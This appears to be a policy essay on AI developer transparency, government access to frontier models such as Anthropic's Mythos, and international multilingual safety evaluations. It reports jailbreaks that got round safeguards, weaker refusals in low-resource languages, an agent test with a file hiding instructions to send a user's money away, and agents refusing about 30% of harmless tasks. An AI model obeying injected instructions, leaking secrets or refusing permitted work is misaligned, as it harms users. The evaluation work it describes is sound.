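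Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding most test results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Regulators require much of this, so drug companies are a little less willing to publish than the comparison suggests. But it does show that an industry can publish evidence about a product without publishing how to make it. A rival would also gain little from knowing what share of a dataset is in Kinyarwanda.

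The California report claims that the industry could become more transparent without sacrificing any of the values that companies say conflict with transparency. IBM's near-complete disclosures support this, at least for cheaper models.

### Legal liability

A company that looks hard for faults creates a written record that a claimant's lawyer can later use to show the company knew about them, while a careless rival has no such record. If developers must publish everything they find, they may look less. Dranove and Jin report this result from models by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, giving the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about developers' scrutiny of their own internal governance.

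Fear of liability convincingly explains why companies withhold information, but it alone does not justify withholding it from the public or a vetted government. If a company hides a known fault from a hospital, patients bear a risk that the company could have warned them about.

There may be a case for giving some protection to companies that report early. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which shield a company from some legal consequences of reporting a risk. A narrow safe harbour could stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence but still let them prove fault in other ways. A broad one could remove the remedies that Eswatini and Lesotho asked for in Geneva.

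American companies could also object that a law requiring them to publish would compel speech and violate the First Amendment, a concern the California report acknowledges. The First Amendment may limit what US lawmakers can require, but it gives companies no reason to refuse to disclose information voluntarily.

Charnock and colleagues mention a less respectable motive for withholding information: disclosure could reveal weak safety practices and damage a company's reputation. That doesn't justify withholding it from either audience, and buyers need the information most when those practices are weak.

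### The burden on small firms

A company with 30 employees may have to write much the same report as one with thousands. If buyers treat missing information as a bad sign, they will penalize small developers for lacking staff rather than for bad products. A startup that builds a good model for East African languages could lose a contract to a larger company with a worse model but more compliance staff. Developing governments that want local AI industries should take this risk seriously.

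The cost of reporting doesn't justify silence from a frontier developer. Even a $1 million reporting programme would add less than 1% to a training bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. For small firms, the cost does justify shorter reports, with the level of detail depending on what the model can do and who relies on it. A startup selling a triage tool should still tell the health ministry how often the tool misses emergencies.

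### Telling secrets from missing tests

Valid reasons for secrecy also make silence harder to interpret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies markets where the cost of disclosure varies between companies, so a silent company may have a good product but an unusually high disclosure cost. The paper finds that whenever partial disclosure is possible, full unravelling fails a standard test of whether an outcome is believable. In AI, a developer with alarming results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has good reasons for secrecy.

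Sharing more with vetted recipients would help some governments, but it could leave the rest no better informed. Workshop participants favoured giving general findings to a wide audience and details to trusted technical bodies, with access depending partly on security clearance or legal mandate. Rwanda's AI agency may have a mandate from its parliament, but that gives it no authority over a company in San Francisco. Restricted sharing also keeps information out of public view, and the California report argues that public disclosure is much more likely to lead to accountability.

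*Epistemic Norms* proposes a useful intermediate step on its four-level ladder of disclosure. A developer that can't yet release something records that it exists and why it is restricted, then releases it when the risk falls. Developers could extend this to a public list of important tests, marking each one as published, withheld or never run. The list would reveal no attack methods and take little work to produce.

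In the example where a fifth of developers had no results, such a list would show buyers which silent developers had tested their products. Developers with poor results could no longer pass as untested, and if disclosure were free, the score below which developers with results stay silent would fall from 31 to zero. An auditor would have to confirm that the list was accurate, and a developer could still avoid bad news by not running the test.

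## Access to the models themselves

A government that can use a model can check some of the developer's claims without waiting for the developer to publish anything. How much it can check depends on its level of access. There are roughly four levels, and at each one the government still has to take something on trust.

| Level of access | What a government can check | What it still takes on trust |
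|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Accuracy on its own documents and in its own languages, and which requests the safeguards block | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards reduced or removed | Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network | Whether customers get the same model, and how the developer trained it |
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | All of the above on a fixed copy, plus how easily someone could retrain the model to drop its safeguards | The training data, the developer's own tests and any stronger model it has kept back |
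| Internal records | What the training data contained, which tests the developer ran, and how staff use unreleased models | Whether the records are complete |

Outsiders can skip some of these levels. Anyone can download an open-weight model and start at the third level, while METR saw some of Anthropic's internal records without having any weights. A higher level isn't always more useful. Rwanda's health ministry could run its triage test in Kinyarwanda through an ordinary account, and it would learn little more about missed emergencies from having the weights.

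Moving from the first level of access to the second makes a large difference for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge under each safeguard setting. Under the settings for ordinary customers, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Under the settings for vetted defensive teams, filters interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under the settings for vetted penetration testers, filters interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

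So a government testing through an ordinary account would have recorded a success rate of zero for a model that can manage 68%. The zero is decent evidence that the filters work, but not of what happens when someone gets past them. A tester who sees only the unfiltered model can't tell how well the filters work, so a government needs access to both versions to judge the product's risk.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

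The best-documented dispute over access concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

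Within days, companies outside the programme started asking to join. On 17 April, Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, the owner of the payments app Paytm, were among the Indian companies pressing Anthropic to let them test the model on their own systems. Four days later, a similar complaint came from a rich country, when Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said that "all relevant institutions" should have such technology, to avoid distorting competition. Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) adds that he did not want it kept for a select group of big US corporations.

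Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened its rules in May to let partners share key findings outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to the company that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Partners could now warn a bank in Lagos about a flaw, for example, but they were not required to.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name the countries, but the Financial Times did, and Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) repeats the list: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. The list also includes NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Adding the United States and Britain makes 16 countries, which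 matches Anthropic's "more than 15", so the list may well be complete.

India is the only developing country among them. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes the Indian members as a small number of undisclosed organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies that asked for access in April received it.

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the software industry and the US government, but the company did not explain how much influence the government had. Under Anthropic's published criteria, a successful attack on a member's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had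 to meet security requirements before it got the model.

The figure of 100 million disadvantages small countries. An attack that disabled every computer in Rwanda, or the whole banking system of Barbados, would fall far short of it. A Rwandan organisation could reach that scale only if people in many other countries relied on its software. The estimate covered most members but not all, so it was not a strict cut-off. Size can't fully explain the list, though, because Brazil has well over 100 million people and isn't on it. Apart from India, the countries listed are all allies or close partners of the United States, which may have mattered as much as size in determining who could join.

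### Anthropic's reasons for keeping the group small

Anthropic had good reasons to start with a small group. A model that can help a bank find a hole in its software can also help a thief find it, and Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Each additional member increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access. The company also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Defenders therefore had a limited head start, and it made sense to use it to secure the software that most people depend on.

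Choosing large software vendors also helps countries that never joined. When a vendor in Seoul fixes a flaw in a product that Belize uses, Belize can install the fix. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were critical or high-severity. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free regular scans to open-source projects, whose code appears in most software.

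Giving the model to an agency that can't act on its findings is also a problem. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A response team with two engineers might find 500 flaws in government systems that it can't fix, and the list would be dangerous if it leaked.

Even so, these arguments justify starting with a small group better than they justify the choice of members. Shared software is only part of what a government runs. If a local contractor wrote a country's tax system or land registry, no foreign vendor will scan that code. Someone in the country has to do it, and poorly defended systems probably have the most flaws left to find. Anthropic seems to accept much of this. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it meant to extend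 its geographical reach "much further".

Organisations left out of Glasswing could still buy Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on its public model Opus 4.8, while they waited. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, Otto reported for the news site CyberScoop. For an organisation with time to fix vulnerabilities, a weaker model it can use now may do more good than a stronger one it is still waiting for.

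### Washington cuts off foreigners

Ten days after the expansion, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, it received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

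National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns companies that the order could also apply to people who used the models indirectly, through internal tools or other firms' software. A ministry could have lost a service that its contractor had built on Fable 5, even if the ministry had never had an Anthropic account.

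The US government was concerned that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

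Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order denied foreigners help they could have got from a Chinese competitor. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and officials had reason to worry, because a bypass that worked broadly would have given the public most of what Anthropic was restricting to Glasswing. But Anthropic says that nobody had found such a bypass, and that CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards extremely strong.

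The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 26 June. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

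The EU's experience shows how slow getting access to models could be. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, and months of argument followed over the type and scope of that access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but could not access the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Zambia has far less leverage than the EU and could expect to wait longer.

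It is unclear when, or whether, the Indian members received Mythos 5. They may have kept the older Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover it. If Anthropic's statement to Britain's institute was correct, nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, the programme's best model, in early September, three months after India got a place in the programme.

*US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, from the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, reports that in addition to restricting Anthropic, the US government told OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Buying from a second American developer therefore gives a government little protection against losing access.

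Indian banks face this problem with ordinary products too. In *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, Viswanathan and Wadehra (2026) write that many run credit decisions or fraud checks on American models. India's central bank expects them to have a fallback, such as switching suppliers or doing the work in-house. The two lawyers consider the in-house option unrealistic because the banks don't own the computers needed to run such models. They add that developers' contracts typically excuse cut-offs ordered by a government.

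### What an agency can apply for now

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for vetted security teams. Anthropic opened all three of the programme's tiers to applicants and included Mythos 5.1 and later models in each (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Government organisations can apply, and the criteria Help Net Security describes do not include nationality.

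- Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident investigation and finding vulnerabilities in systems that the applicant owns or maintains. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Government teams qualify, but the review may take weeks.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and covers high-risk systems, including power grids, telecom networks, interbank transfers and government administrative networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

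This is a large improvement on June for a country like Kenya or Bangladesh. Its response team can apply on published terms and doesn't need to show that 100 million people depend on it. But the first tier is of limited use for learning what an attacker could do, because filters interrupted 46 of the 50 hacking attempts made under its settings. The systems a government would most want to test fall under the third tier, where the US government helps review applicants. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use, so the organisations picked in April and June keep their lead.

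Applicants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but an agency that uses Mythos to test its tax system for vulnerabilities leaves a record of them with a foreign company. Anthropic has promised to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

There is no public record of how many developing governments have applied or been accepted. Until Anthropic publishes acceptances by country, outsiders cannot tell whether the open criteria have widened membership.

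### Permission to use and a right to test

The programmes above let a government use a model to test its own networks. Testing the model itself, before release and with the developer's help, requires a different sort of agreement. The United States has the fullest one. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them, so that officials can examine both. It also promised:

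- technical staff to work alongside the government's testers;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- its reports on attackers before it publishes them;
- a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

Britain has had a similar but less secure working relationship with Anthropic. Before Fable 5 launched, the British institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic says it is in daily contact with the US and British institutes during critical phases of such work. But even Britain has no enforceable right to this access, as the launch of Mythos 5.1 showed.

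No developer appears to have promised a developing government anything comparable. India's places in Glasswing went to individual organisations that wanted to secure their own code. A Rwandan agency with Defense Access would be a vetted customer. It would learn much about Mythos by using it, but would get no advance look at the next version, no help from Anthropic's engineers in designing a test, and no say over its release. Joint tests with other countries' institutes could let some governments take part in this kind of work, as Kenya's membership of the International Network suggests.

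Commercial deals give governments even less access. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, which will offer Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for clients, including some in the public sector. A ministry could come to depend on Claude through a contractor like this without having any agreement with Anthropic.

### Downloading a model instead

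An open-weight model gives a government the third level of access without anyone's permission. Because the government holds its own copy, the model can't change without warning and nobody abroad can switch it off. The government can test the model in secret. It can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards and see what it does without them, which is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get than any number of ordinary queries. Attackers can do the same. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, says that open weights let people in what it calls Global Majority countries experiment with frontier capabilities and build on them, while critics fear uses such as disinformation or bioterrorism.

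A download reveals much less about how the model was made. The file contains billions of numbers but no list of the documents used to train the model. A government can find out that the model is poor at Khmer, but not how much Khmer text its developer collected or discarded. It also can't find out which dangers the developer tested for, what the results were, how staff use the model internally, or whether they have a stronger one. Inspecting the numbers can't rule out hidden behaviour, because researchers can't yet interpret them reliably enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, yet both scored poorly on data in the 2025 transparency index. A government can often learn more about a model's behaviour from open weights than from a system card, but the weights are a poor substitute for disclosure about the developer.

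The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models on sale. The gap seems to be wider in hacking, and wider still when the comparison is with models that developers have not released. Even a six-month-old open-weight model is useful to an agency defending a network. Criminals can download the same model, so if it breaks into the agency's test network, the agency knows that criminals could do at least as much. The agency can run this test without permission from a US developer or the US government. A failed attempt offers little reassurance, because the best closed models are more capable. If Anthropic's June forecast was right, rivals will have models of Mythos's class between December 2026 and June 2027, and some may lack safeguards.

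The UN's scientific panel argued more broadly for alternatives in its second brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel recommends choosing technology that suits the problem and the available resources. It considers data the layer with the most reuse value and the least investment, and reports that developers have successfully adapted language models at modest cost with open weights, rented computers and well-chosen local data. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), adds that narrow applications in health and agriculture already have documented benefits.

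This is sensible advice for the Rwandan clinics. A small open model that developers adapt with Kinyarwanda medical conversations might well be better at triage than a frontier model, and the ministry could keep the same version for years. Renting computers matters because few developing countries own many of the right kind. The Next Web (2026) cites the panel's July finding that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the shortage is a smaller obstacle to this approach than to building a frontier model.

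The panel went further and suggested that countries taking this route can "sidestep many AI risks". That is true of risks from a country's own use of AI, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not of attacks from outside.

Open models also need as much local testing as closed ones. UNIN's summary describes large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and safety protections that are easier to bypass in some of them. At the Bridgetown summit, panel member Vukosi Marivate made the same point about African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Генсек ООН Гутерреш закликав обговорити глобальні правила безпеки ШІ*. The panel proposes building test sets with native speakers. A government could use the same set on every model it considers, open or closed, and again on each new version.

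Most of the downloadable models come from China, whose president offered in September to help set up an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. The offer would give members like Ethiopia and Indonesia models that the US government can't withdraw. But the models come with little of the safety documentation that American developers publish. Downloading them also gives a country no influence over how later models are developed, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) treats influence over AI development as part of the AI divide, along with access to AI.

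China may also become a less dependable supplier. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports, so Beijing does not seem to intend a general ban. However, officials could delay licences for future models. If they did, a government could keep running a model it had already downloaded, but that model would fall further behind whatever attackers were using.

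## Shared evaluations

A government that cannot get a developer's help can still test models with other governments. The main forum for this is the International Network, which ten AI safety institutes and equivalent offices launched in San Francisco in November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them.

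The Network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later tests up to October 2026. The models tested are now far behind the frontier, so the results are more useful for learning how to test models than for deciding which to buy.

### How a joint test works

The second exercise checked how well two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe roughly these steps:

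1. **Choose the risk.** The institutes picked violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each one they wrote down what would count as an acceptable answer.
2. **Write and translate the items.** They took 699 English prompts from public datasets. Machines and people translated them, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
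3. **Get the models.** They chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need the developers' permission.
4. **Run the test.** Singapore ran all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot, after trial runs to settle details such as the maximum length of an answer. Australia and Japan also ran one language each themselves.
5. **Grade the answers.** A third AI model graded them first. People fluent in each language then graded them using Singapore's guide, and the human grade counted where the two differed.
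6. **Compare results.** Each institute analysed its own languages and discussed borderline cases with the others. Singapore led the overall analysis.
7. **Publish.** The institutes released the datasets and a report, but did not reveal which of the two models got which score.

The last decision greatly reduces the report's value to a buyer. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, but a ministry in Nairobi choosing between them could not tell which was safer.

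Grading is probably the largest burden for a small institute. Putting 699 prompts to two models produces about 1,400 answers per language. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about 117 hours, or three working weeks, and having a second person grade every answer would double that. Most languages in the exercise had few graders and little cross-checking.

The table compares the three exercises. None of the published reports describes testing a model before its release, and none lists a developer as a participant. The results could therefore inform buyers and the development of later versions, but not the decision to release the model.

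| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other participants | Not named | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; some US input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two unnamed models in the language tests, one closed and one open-weight; two open-source models in the hacking tests |
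| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Items | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| Kenya's recorded role | None | Graded and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and graded Kiswahili, helped analyse the hacking tests |

### November 2024: one model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began by giving the same tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already public. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they wanted to compare methods and knew that two of the three tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

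On school maths problems, Singapore's team at first scored the model at 89.9%, while the American team scored it at 96.4%. The teams compared code and logs, and traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how long a response they let the model write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 for the American team and 73.3 for the British team. The American team had put more work into its instructions to the model.

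Differences this large could easily reverse a buyer's ranking of two products. Singapore could also compare its results with those of two other teams running the same test. An institute working alone might well have published 89.9% without noticing anything wrong.

The United States ran the third test, which measured general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The American team gave the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Network members suggested using examples in each language next time.

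### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, against 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's jailbreaking answers were acceptable. A shortage of data can't fully explain these results, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of written text and are supported by wealthy institutes. Privacy results were also worse in English than in several other languages.

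Kenya's institute contributed the analysis of Kiswahili. It found that a model sometimes gave part of a harmful answer before explaining that the act was illegal, and in one case revealed a secret word while stating that it would not. Other answers were in English or missed the question. When asked what to do after someone hacks your online tax account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions.

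The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or lower in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The disagreements most often occurred when the model opened with a warning but then helped anyway, and the grader gave credit for the warning.

A low rate of disagreement between an automated grader and people can hide a serious weakness. Japan's institute published counts for 800 answers from the two models. People judged 111 of them unacceptable, and the automated grader passed 59 of those. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. So the grader agreed with people about acceptability 93% of the time but missed more than half of the unacceptable answers.

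According to the Japanese team, the human graders could also see the automated grades, which may have biased them towards agreement. The low figure for Kiswahili is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers, noticed that one prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. A prompt that asks for something illegal in one country may be harmless in another, so Kenyan graders need prompts that fit Kenyan law and are written in good Kiswahili.

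Britain led a second strand of the exercise, on hacking. France contributed its own test, and Japan and South Korea translated test items.

### July 2025: agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The tools were simulated.

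The larger, closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open one between 14% and 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the closed model's results.

An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, for example by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, it failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a single run, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

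Agents were harder to grade automatically than conversations. One AI grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient. When an agent received a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the AI graders classed the request as harmless. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The institutes tried to reduce an earlier problem by keeping the automated grades off the main sheet that human graders used.

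For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on 119 tasks. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. Ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five. An institute with a small budget could have saved a lot of money if it had known this beforehand. But the savings may not carry over to current models, which can make much better use of a long run.

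### Kenya's part in the work

In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published roles of all ten members and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya's ten fraud tasks ran on Singapore's platform and under its scoring rules. The reports may leave out some of the work, and Kenya may have preferred this division of labour. Lack of money can't fully explain why neither country is recorded as running a model, since Canada is rich.

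The order of names on the reports suggests that Kenya had four contributors in each of the last two exercises, Singapore had 12 in each, and Australia had 14 in the third. Australia also needed outside expertise for the second exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names five research groups that provided it, including a university institute and a security company. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no public record shows that it has its own computing power.

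Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead the evaluation of at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and to have direct access to the model and computing power. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools. These conditions are sensible. For example, a country that writes test tasks but can't decide how to score them has limited influence over the results.

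Still, part of the problem is easier to solve than the paper suggests. The second exercise's datasets are public, Moonshot is open-source, and anyone can download the models. Kenya's four staff could rent computers and rerun the Kiswahili test without asking Singapore. They would need ordinary paid access to do the same with a closed model.

### How much worse than English?

Studies from outside the Network report larger gaps. *LSR* (2026) put matching harmful requests to models in English and four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which each have tens of millions of native speakers. The models refused about 90% of the requests in English but only 35% to 55% in the other languages. Part of the difference from the Network's results arises because the Network counted acceptable answers, and an answer can be acceptable without being a refusal.

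Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety when a model barely understands the language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three models never refused a harmful prompt in Yoruba, and GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. But a model that misunderstands a request for help with fraud may give a useless answer. In English and Nigerian Pidgin, models that refused more often were much less likely to give harmful help (correlations of −0.84 and −0.97), but the link was much weaker in Yoruba (−0.41). Aya 101, one of the three models that never refused in Yoruba, was deliberately trained on the language and still understood it poorly.

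The study therefore recommends reporting how often a model understood the prompt alongside how often it refused. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, supports this. English answers were mostly safe and well written, while African-language answers were more often poor on both counts. Garbled text can look like a refusal. A model that seems safe for this reason could become more dangerous as its Yoruba improves, unless its safeguards improve too.

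*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested AI safety in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers between them. Safety verdicts agreed across the languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because if the figure counts only prompts where all 12 languages got the same verdict, each language could independently match the usual verdict about 84% of the time and still produce a figure that low (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). Even so, a model that behaves differently on about one prompt in six when the language changes is a problem for a national service in India.

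Evidence on Caribbean creoles is thinner. For *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) had native speakers write prompts about Haitian culture. Models performed worse and less evenly in Haitian Creole than in French, and their answers showed French influence. The study tested cultural knowledge, so it doesn't show how well safeguards work in Haitian Creole.

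All these studies predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. The newest models may have smaller gaps, but a government can find out only by testing them or reading results for its own languages.

### What an English-only system card leaves out

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 90% of 1,000 harmful requests in English, letting 100 through. If its refusal rate in Hausa is 45%, the middle of the range in *LSR*, it would let 550 of the same requests through in that language. The English figure would be accurate, but a reader in Abuja would have no way to see how much less often the model refuses in Hausa.

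Adding a few languages to the test would not help much if the developer published only an average. If 5% of the requests were in Hausa and the rest in English, the overall refusal rate would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 45%, or about 88%, which most readers would take for a normal result.

For this reason, the industry's Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down by language and by type of harm. It also wants developers to check their automated graders separately in each language. In its July guidance, the Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely written ones. Most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

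Nobody can test every language in depth. The Forum suggests full tests for a few high-priority languages, basic tests for more, and a minimum safety standard for the rest. That is a reasonable way to divide limited effort, but Kinyarwanda would probably be in the last group, so Rwanda would have to organise most of the testing itself.

### Rwanda, India and the UN centres

At the UN in September, Rwanda offered to host a regional testing centre and to help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced AI systems. KT Press did not report a budget, staff numbers or partner countries for the proposed centre. At the same meeting, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, called for common methods of evaluation.

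Shared evaluations suit the region because its languages cross borders. Kiswahili is a national or official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so a good Kiswahili test developed in one of them would serve all three. A regional centre could keep the datasets, train graders and let each country take charge of the languages it knows best.

More African expertise is also available than the Network's membership reflects. Adan and colleagues describe 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa, eight of them African-led. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu using about 20 hours of high-end computing time. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, built a benchmark covering 64 African languages. A South African university team analysed sentiment in five languages without outside funding, using volunteers, its own computers and some paid cloud services.

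Computing power was therefore affordable for some useful tests. Continuing the work beyond one project was harder. All 12 ran on temporary grants, credits or other short-term resources, and one had to combine five sources. A centre in Kigali would add most by paying permanent staff to repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out.

It should probably leave tests for biological and chemical weapons to others at first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these tests require scarce people who are both fluent in the language and expert in the science. Export controls may also restrict which foreigners can handle the test questions. Fraud, health advice and everyday safeguards are easier to start with, and local knowledge matters more there.

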